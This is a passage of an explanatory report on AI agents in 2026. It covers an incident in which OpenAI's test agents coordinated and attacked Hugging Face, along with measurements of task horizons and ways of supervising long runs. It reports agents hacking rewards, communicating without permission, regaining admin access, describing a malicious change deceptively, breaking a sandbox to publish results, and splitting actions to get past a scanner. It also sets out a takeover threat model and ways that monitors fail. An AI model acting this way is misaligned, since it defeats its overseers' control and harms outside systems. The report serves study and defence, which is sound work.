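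Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay not written on behalf of METR. Six months earlier, the typical known case of reward hacking involved a single agent editing its tests or opening an answer file. Compared with that, Cotra wrote, the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

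Cotra fears that agents could set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer and more capable models, try to make those models serve the group, and weaken the company's security and monitoring. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more and more of its work, until the agents effectively controlled its operations and the development of its next models. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on these systems by then, the agents could seize power. In late August 2026, Cotra thought that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, but she gave no date for the last.

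The incident supports parts of this account. Over a thousand agents found one another without permission, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The closest match to Cotra's later steps came on 19 July, when agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the internal software service, in effect continuing their work. But nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that either group was trying to keep itself going.

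The main weakness in the takeover reading is that the agents were trying to pass a test. They ran on budgets that OpenAI had given them, and the attack faded once most of the coordinators' runs ended. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its review of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Nobody has measured the distance to a takeover, so Cotra's "more than 50%" is best read as an expression of how surprised she was.

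Cotra argues that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on fooling people. The evidence that this would have been easy is thin, since METR's assessment in the spring had found stealth to be one of agents' weakest skills. But monitoring was so poor that these agents did not need to be stealthy. They made little effort to hide from people and even knocked out a shared service, yet they kept going for eleven days after setting up their second board.

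### Rogue models or poor security?

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender reject talk of "rogue" models. They argue in an MIT Technology Review opinion piece, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), that the hacking incidents were failures of security. Like Techdirt, they object to describing software as if it were a person, because this makes the product seem powerful and moves responsibility from the company to the product. In an October interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru argued that companies should face liability under existing laws, and accused them of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit themselves.

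The record gives OpenAI's critics a lot of support. OpenAI ran agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards on a system from which they could reach the internet. It resumed testing two days after finding that someone had taken administrator control of part of that system. OpenAI itself says some early signals should have triggered a faster response. People who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously have made similar complaints. Huo (2026) reports in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers think the leading companies are too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind.

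Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. In Bouke's formula, overstepping requires both an attempt and an environment that lets it succeed. Gebru and Bender mostly discuss the environment. A few agents saw the same opportunity and declined it, so the agents' own tendencies also mattered. The attack also relied partly on previously unknown software flaws, which ordinary good security practice might not have protected against.

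None of this makes OpenAI less responsible. It trained the models, chose the test and decided what to monitor. Its decisions led to the agents' tendency to attempt an attack as much as to the weak sandbox, so the argument about liability doesn't depend on whether "rogue" is the right word for the agents.

OpenAI accepts that both things failed. It lists four patterns in the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from one another. It also says it should have used more of its safeguards in internal tests. Its training records support much of this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits, and some earned rewards for it, so OpenAI had been unintentionally strengthening the behaviour.

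OpenAI's technical report is less convincing when it attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Blocked tasks, improvised message boards and unauthorised internet access had all appeared together in May, and agents had taken over the internal software service in June. Other companies have had comparable incidents, so a single unusually persistent research model cannot explain them all. Gebru and Bender mention disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems.

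After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to show how much the missing safeguards mattered. It found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use. This preliminary result suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how people set the agents up. But some risk could remain in a very large test. A hundredfold cut in the number of agents on the board would leave about twelve, and it took only one agent to start the board and one to find the way into Hugging Face.

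### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI let the outside investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not study the message boards in training or the later takeover of OpenAI's own servers. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had developed, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators couldn't experiment on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

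Even within that period, people had far too much material to read, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 working years for all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

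These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had deceptively described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but were not confident that they would have caught a lie.

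The records were also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. The main facts of the attack do not depend on the missing records, because OpenAI's account and the outside investigation agree on the sequence of events. Findings that something did not happen are much less certain. The investigators found no large-scale falsification of transcripts and little effort to deceive people, but successful falsification would have been the hardest thing for them to detect.

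## Do the measured task lengths hold up in real work and real attacks?

The attack on Hugging Face took place on a real company's servers, but most of the evidence about how much agents can do alone comes from test tasks, which differ from ordinary work in ways that mostly favour the agent. An agent that can't do a week of real work probably can't carry out a week-long attack either, although some kinds of harm are easier than doing a job well.

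### Why test tasks are easier than real ones

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes benchmark tasks as well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A real job may have none of these qualities. Suppose a manager asks a programmer to make a shop's checkout page faster. A benchmark version of the job would name the page, set a target of two seconds and supply a program that measures the loading time. At work, the programmer might have to find out which customers are complaining, know that one slow step is there because the lawyers asked for it, and agree the change with a colleague who is rewriting the same file. No program can fully score the result, because it also has to satisfy the customers, the lawyers and the colleague.

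Prior knowledge also affects how long people take. In METR's early work, contractors who were new to a codebase took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers to fix the same problems. Most of the people METR times are similarly new to the work, so a task labelled "two hours" might take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon can replace two hours of a newcomer's work, but much less of an experienced employee's.

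METR scored many of its original tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as irreversible mistakes or an environment that changes during the task. No task had more than eight. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same pace as on the cleaner ones. This is a reason to expect agents to be worse at real work than on the benchmark but to improve at a similar pace, although a lot of real work is messier than any task in the comparison.

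### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* (2025) described an early, now dated, comparison of automatic and human scoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 jobs from real open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff reviewed some of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could have merged into its code without further work.

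In a larger comparison, described in a March note on code changes (METR, 2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

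Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

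Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source projects often check for one particular change and may reject other valid solutions. But METR's maintainers found few such cases when they reviewed a small set of changes that had failed the tests. The changes covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a solution to only one of them.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. METR therefore does not treat the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. The models are also more than a year old. The gap seemed to widen by about 10 percentage points a year, but the evidence for this was weak. Among models that were the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

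A gap of this size has a surprisingly large effect on time horizons. Suppose that, at every task length, people accept 55% of the work that passes the tests. For half of its work to be acceptable, an agent must then pass the tests 91% of the time (0.5/0.55). With the slope of 0.8 from the GPT-5 example, METR's formula gives

t/h = (0.09/0.91)^(1/0.8) ≈ 0.056

The horizon becomes about 18 times shorter, which reduces GPT-5's from 2 hours 17 minutes to less than 8 minutes. Because the curve is so shallow, a moderate difference in success rates produces a very large difference in horizons. The doubling time stays the same as long as the 55% stays constant.

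### Do agents save people time?

Code that needs fixing can still be useful to a person. METR tested this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025, in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them faster, as METR (2025) noted in a progress report. The trial is still the best evidence that people misjudge these tools, but the tools it tested are long out of date.

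A follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the original trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. If AI saved 90% of the time on a fifth of a developer's work and 5% on the rest, it would cut the total by 22%, but a trial that missed that fifth would measure only 5%. METR had also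 reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record.

By February 2026, METR thought that recent models sped developers up materially, but it has no trial as clean as its earlier one to show by how much. In its May survey of AI users, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work, and 3 times in speed. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025, at about the time METR's trial measured a slowdown among a different group of people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

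Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

Usage data are firmer, and they show that people are giving agents longer jobs, but they don't show whether the agents finish them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex at least one job that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold over the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

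### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, comes closer to answering that by estimating how often the company's agents completed research tasks from its staff without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from putting those rates into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale.

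| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far from the pace on METR's tests. The 80% horizon hardly changed, and it is less reliable because it is far below the length of the shortest task in either band.

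Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day.

OpenAI's earlier report in September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), emphasised that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Rundown AI pointed out that more than half of the report's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and that its success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If many of the uncertain cases were failures, the true success rates are lower than the charts show.

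### Naam's 33-fold gap

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that these company data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into the METR horizon it implies at 80% success. He then compares that horizon with the 80% horizon that the company's own data imply for the same model. The ECI-based horizon is 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

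For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios use the same internal figures, the matched estimates were between six and seven hours. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, was further off than those estimates, with ratios of 111 and 114.

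The 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's two success rates, so Naam's starting point looks sound. A ratio of horizons is harder to interpret. The reviews by maintainers suggest that stricter scoring alone could shorten a horizon 18-fold. Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for METR tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken barely predicts difficulty. If OpenAI's tasks behave similarly, a small change in ability could move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other.

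Naam lists three objections to the argument:

- **ECI may be the wrong measure.** Converting one index into another adds error. But METR's direct measurements also give recent models far longer horizons than OpenAI's internal data do, so a better conversion would probably not remove the gap.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** This could explain some of the 133-fold ratio, which compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's internal work. It can't explain much of the 33-fold one, which compares like with like.
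- **Some of the tasks may be impossible.** Employees sometimes ask for things that no one could do as requested, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of all tasks were like this, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% success at any length.

The strongest objection is that some of the tasks are impossible, and the table's numbers allow a rough test of it. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in both bands are impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks is about 33 minutes, twice the original estimate. If 40% are impossible, the horizon is about 2.4 hours. That would close much of the gap, but it would be unusual for a research company's staff to set impossible tasks 40% of the time.

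Differences in prior knowledge could explain much of the remaining gap. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a task it estimates at one hour may take METR's newcomers several. The agent would then be as capable as METR's tests suggest, but would save the company much less time than its horizon seems to imply.

Naam is therefore right that an employer cannot treat a METR horizon as the length of job an agent can be given without checking its work. His claim that real ability is growing much more slowly than the charts suggest depends heavily on using an 80% success threshold. At 50%, OpenAI's data show fast growth.

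### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR studied Anthropic's overall research progress from inside the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

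The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of ECI. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

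METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as the baseline, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could also be explained by a one-time jump with Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Results from unreleased models make that explanation less plausible.

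Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning about causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled what the causes were.

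Anthropic's public account was also less informative than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

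### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal essay written without access to the redacted evidence. This is because a model's capabilities depend both on the computing power used to train it and on better methods, which get more out of each unit of computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.

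Better methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these are about equally important:

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making progress in methods two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. The easiest discoveries also run out faster when research speeds up, so Cotra suggests that the gain in labour may now have to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

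The answer depends on how much weight is given to labour relative to experiments. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the necessary range would be about 2.7 to 4.8, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. Reports of a twelvefold increase don't settle the question, because developers judged their own speed so badly in 2025.

Agents may also speed up only part of a researcher's work. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) thought their gain was plausibly more than twofold, and modelled how it depends on coding:

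U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the overall gain, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding and now code eight times faster. If code can't substitute for other work (σ = 0), the overall gain is 1.8 times, and even instant coding could only double their output. If it substitutes fairly easily (σ = 2), the gain is 4.5 times. METR does not know which value of σ fits AI research, so it tested a range.

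METR's finding at Anthropic and Naam's critique can both be right. METR measured progress in well-specified tasks, and Naam agrees that agents look strong on those. A research team can also work much faster while people handle the parts that agents do badly. Replacing those people would be harder, because models are still weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

### Research that needs judgement

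METR's November tests included tasks without a clear answer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models are improving at this too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Even when a model's work passes that bar, METR evidently may not want to use it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because they don't produce a simple count of passes and failures to plot.

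Training may explain why models lag on such tasks. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is much easier when a program can check for success. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

### From work to harm

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that doing well on a test is very different from having power in the world. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and are most careful where mistakes could do serious harm. They also think the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent email whether a person or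 an AI wrote it.

Their view implies that benchmarks overstate the danger as well as the usefulness of agents. That is true of some harms, but an attack can also be simpler than a job:

| Feature of the harmful task | Effect | Where it matters most | Where it matters little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent must stay hidden | Harder | Long intrusions, lasting rogue deployments | Accidents, quick thefts |
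| It needs good judgement | Harder | Plans to escape control, fully automated AI research | Attacks using known methods |
| Defenders respond | Harder | Attacks on well-watched networks | Attacks on neglected systems |
| It has physical steps | Harder | Biological and other physical attacks | Attacks carried out entirely on computers |
| The agent can check its progress | Easier | Finding software flaws, breaking into systems | Staying hidden, influencing people |
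| Failed tries cost little | Easier | Attacks on many targets, bulk fraud | Attacks that one alarm would end |
| Quality is unimportant | Easier | Theft, sabotage, cheating on a test | Operations that must keep running for months |

A maintainer may reject a change because the code is ugly or because it breaks something elsewhere in the project. Neither flaw matters to an attacker whose code only has to work once, so the gap between how many changes pass tests and how many maintainers accept applies only partly to cyberattacks. It applies more to a rogue deployment, which would need software that keeps working while people look for it.

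Naam's ratio is also a poor guide to attacks, because it comes from the mix of work at two AI companies. At OpenAI alone, success ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of task. Breaking into a network resembles the better-defined tasks in that range. OpenAI's models have already completed a realistic network attack in every finished run, though no defenders were responding.

Even if the 33-fold discount applied to hacking in full, we still wouldn't know how often a long attack succeeds. An agent with a 40-hour horizon in tests would have a horizon of about 73 minutes in real attacks. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.8, it would still complete a 40-hour operation about 6% of the time. That would be too unreliable for an employer, but enough for a criminal with a hundred targets. On Ord's original constant-hazard curve, the chance would be about one in ten billion. No data can show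 which curve is right so far beyond the horizon.

The sceptics' best evidence is that Irregular's tests showed almost no improvement in evading detection. An agent may never find out that a defender has noticed it, so it gets little chance to learn stealth by trial and error. But defenders can use this weakness only if they are watching, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face while making little effort to hide.

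Slow adoption protects people from accidents more than from attacks. A hospital or power company that waits for proof that agents are reliable avoids the accidents an unreliable one would cause, but criminals can still use their own agents to attack its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening those computers' defences, but this works only if defenders move quickly enough.

Evidence that agents are weak at messy work is a reason to worry more about accidents. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. On the rest, they failed or a person had to step in. Most such failures probably waste only time and money. Whether one does lasting damage depends largely on what the agent was allowed to change and whether anyone checked its work first.

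## How can people supervise an agent that works for hours?

People can limit an agent's access before a long job, watch and interrupt it during the job, and inspect its work afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls this layering "defense in depth". If one safeguard fails, another should still prevent the harm, limit it or alert somebody. Longer runs weaken some safeguards more than others. An agent blocked from the customer database stays blocked however long it runs, but a person who read every approval request carefully on Monday may well have stopped doing so by Friday.

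### Before the run: permissions, isolation and limits

An agent asked to speed up a shop's checkout page needs permission to edit that page's code. It doesn't need access to the customer database or the staff's email, and without that access it can't delete or leak what they contain. Narrow permissions also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, worries more about prompt injection than about accidents.

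Limiting an agent's permissions takes extra setup and causes more interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use its models, found that when its programming agent Claude Code stopped work by itself, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access. Employees can avoid these interruptions by giving agents all of their own permissions, which METR found to be common at technology companies.

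Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. This figure is approximate because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could see only part of each customer's system. It is also weak evidence of how much harm the safeguards prevented.

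Isolation limits the damage when an agent finds a way around its permissions, but a single sandbox may not hold for long. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of a model built for very long runs. Staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published them there. Earlier models had given up on that step.

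After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists the first changes. The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, meaning access that stays on even when nobody needs it. It also designed its network controls so that compromising one component would not alone give access to the internet.

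By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A sandbox restricts what the agent may do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates it from the real hardware, and an outer boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

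Several barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. If an agent had a 10% chance of getting through each of three independent barriers, it would get through all three 0.1% of the time. One badly configured service that spans all three would remove that advantage. After a configuration flaw gave a research model limited internet access in September, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

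OpenAI says the August work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs were still on hold when it published. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes a similar point about ordinary users, saying that sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability.

People also have to loosen an agent's isolation when they want it to do real work. OpenAI's employees use new models that have access to the internet and to the company's internal chat and source code. The company treats this as a big change in risk, and at that stage it relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's training.

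Limits on time and spending are easier to set up. A 30-minute limit would have prevented the publication on GitHub, but it would also rule out most of the work that people want long-running agents for. A spending limit has to be revised regularly as agents get cheaper. On AISI's Zero Energy range, a $200 limit would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, but at most half of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra's runs.

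Splitting work into short runs doesn't reduce the risk much if each run continues from the last. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance per hour of finding a way around its restrictions. That chance rises to about 15% over eight hours and 55% over forty. Five eight-hour runs carry the same 55% chance, unless somebody checks the work between runs or each run starts without the previous one's discoveries. At Hugging Face, agents near the end of their budgets passed work to others, so a limit on each agent would not have limited the project.

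### Why checkpoints wear out

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. That works for a ten-minute job. On a run of 2,000 actions, a person who spent ten seconds on each request would need more than five and a half hours. With only 20 minutes, they would have about half a second per request.

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, puts the approval rate at 93%. Careful reviewers would also approve 93% of requests if that many were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But at that rate most reviews change nothing, which makes it tempting to stop doing them.

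Later requests in a long run are also harder to judge. Whether an agent should delete a folder at step 1,000 may depend on something it did at step 40, and a reviewer who was away would have to reconstruct the steps in between.

Anthropic's study shows how people respond. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stepped in on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

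Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting suggest that they mostly watch for poor work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm, although some of the corrections may have done so. Someone also has to be there to interrupt, which is unlikely if the agent works overnight.

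The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January, after which that figure fell slightly. Anthropic concludes that people gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. The data are almost a year old, and later figures for OpenAI's Codex show people handing over much longer jobs.

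Harder tasks also got less supervision. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that more of the complex tasks may come from experienced users, who less often approve each step by hand.

One answer is to require human approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic classed 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. At that rate, a run of 2,000 actions would need 16 approvals. If a reviewer spent two minutes reading each request properly, all 16 would take about half an hour.

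It is hard to decide which actions qualify. Copying a file looks reversible, but it can leak a secret, and nobody can undo that. A series of small edits may also do damage that no single edit would. The 0.8% comes mostly from software work, where programmers can often restore an earlier version, so an agent that handles payments would need many more checkpoints.

Companies are also handing some approvals to other models. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses automatic checks to approve routine actions. OpenAI requires most employees who use Codex to turn on a similar system, which sends risky-looking actions back to the user. Willison thinks auto mode is better than constant requests to a person but notes that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. It therefore works better alongside narrow permissions than in place of them.

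### Monitors and their false alarms

A monitor checks what the agent is doing without making it wait for approval. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitors can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies, and trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. The primer also warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

Checking each action separately is not enough on a long run. OpenAI's long-running model once got past a security scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable, and openly described this in its reasoning. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

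OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the company designed the safeguards around the same failures and the model may not have repeated its original behaviour in every replay.

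The main ongoing burden of monitoring is checking false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, a run of 2,000 actions produces two false alarms on average, which one person can easily check. But a company with a thousand such runs a day gets 2,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 167 hours, a full working day for 21 people.

Suppose also that one run in a thousand contains a harmful action, and that the monitor catches 90% of these. The reviewers would then see about 2,200 false alarms for every real one, which creates the same fatigue as approval requests. The table compares two ways to lighten the load, using invented catch rates:

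| Monitoring method | False alarms a day | Review time a day | Share of harmful actions caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 2,000 | 167 hours | 90% |
| The same monitor made less sensitive, with a 0.01% rate | 200 | 17 hours | 60% |
| The original monitor, then a second that dismisses 95% of its false alarms and 10% of its real ones | 100 | 8 hours | 81% |

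A second monitor reduces the review work without missing as many real cases, provided it is good at telling them from false alarms. OpenAI's system works roughly this way, with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

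OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous. By November it was monitoring every internal use of frontier models with tools. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had shown how urgent they were.

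Longer runs create more review work even if the number of runs stays the same, because false alarms grow with the number of actions. If each action had a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm and every alarm paused the agent, only about 14% of 2,000-action runs would finish without a needless pause (0.999^2000), and almost no 20,000-action runs would. Companies therefore have an incentive to make their monitors less sensitive as agents work for longer.

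### How much can monitors learn from written reasoning?

An agent's written reasoning often shows what it is trying to achieve, even when its actions don't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argued that reading this reasoning gave people an unusual opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave, though it would miss some misbehaviour. Investigators later relied on written reasoning to work out why agents had attacked Hugging Face.

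This method relies on models needing to write out their reasoning. METR found that in early 2026 the most advanced models still needed to do so on hard problems. In a January note on testing monitors, METR (2026) suggested that this text might make cheating or hidden goals easier to detect. In March, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this could change.

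In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that article, adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site ifeng Tech gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

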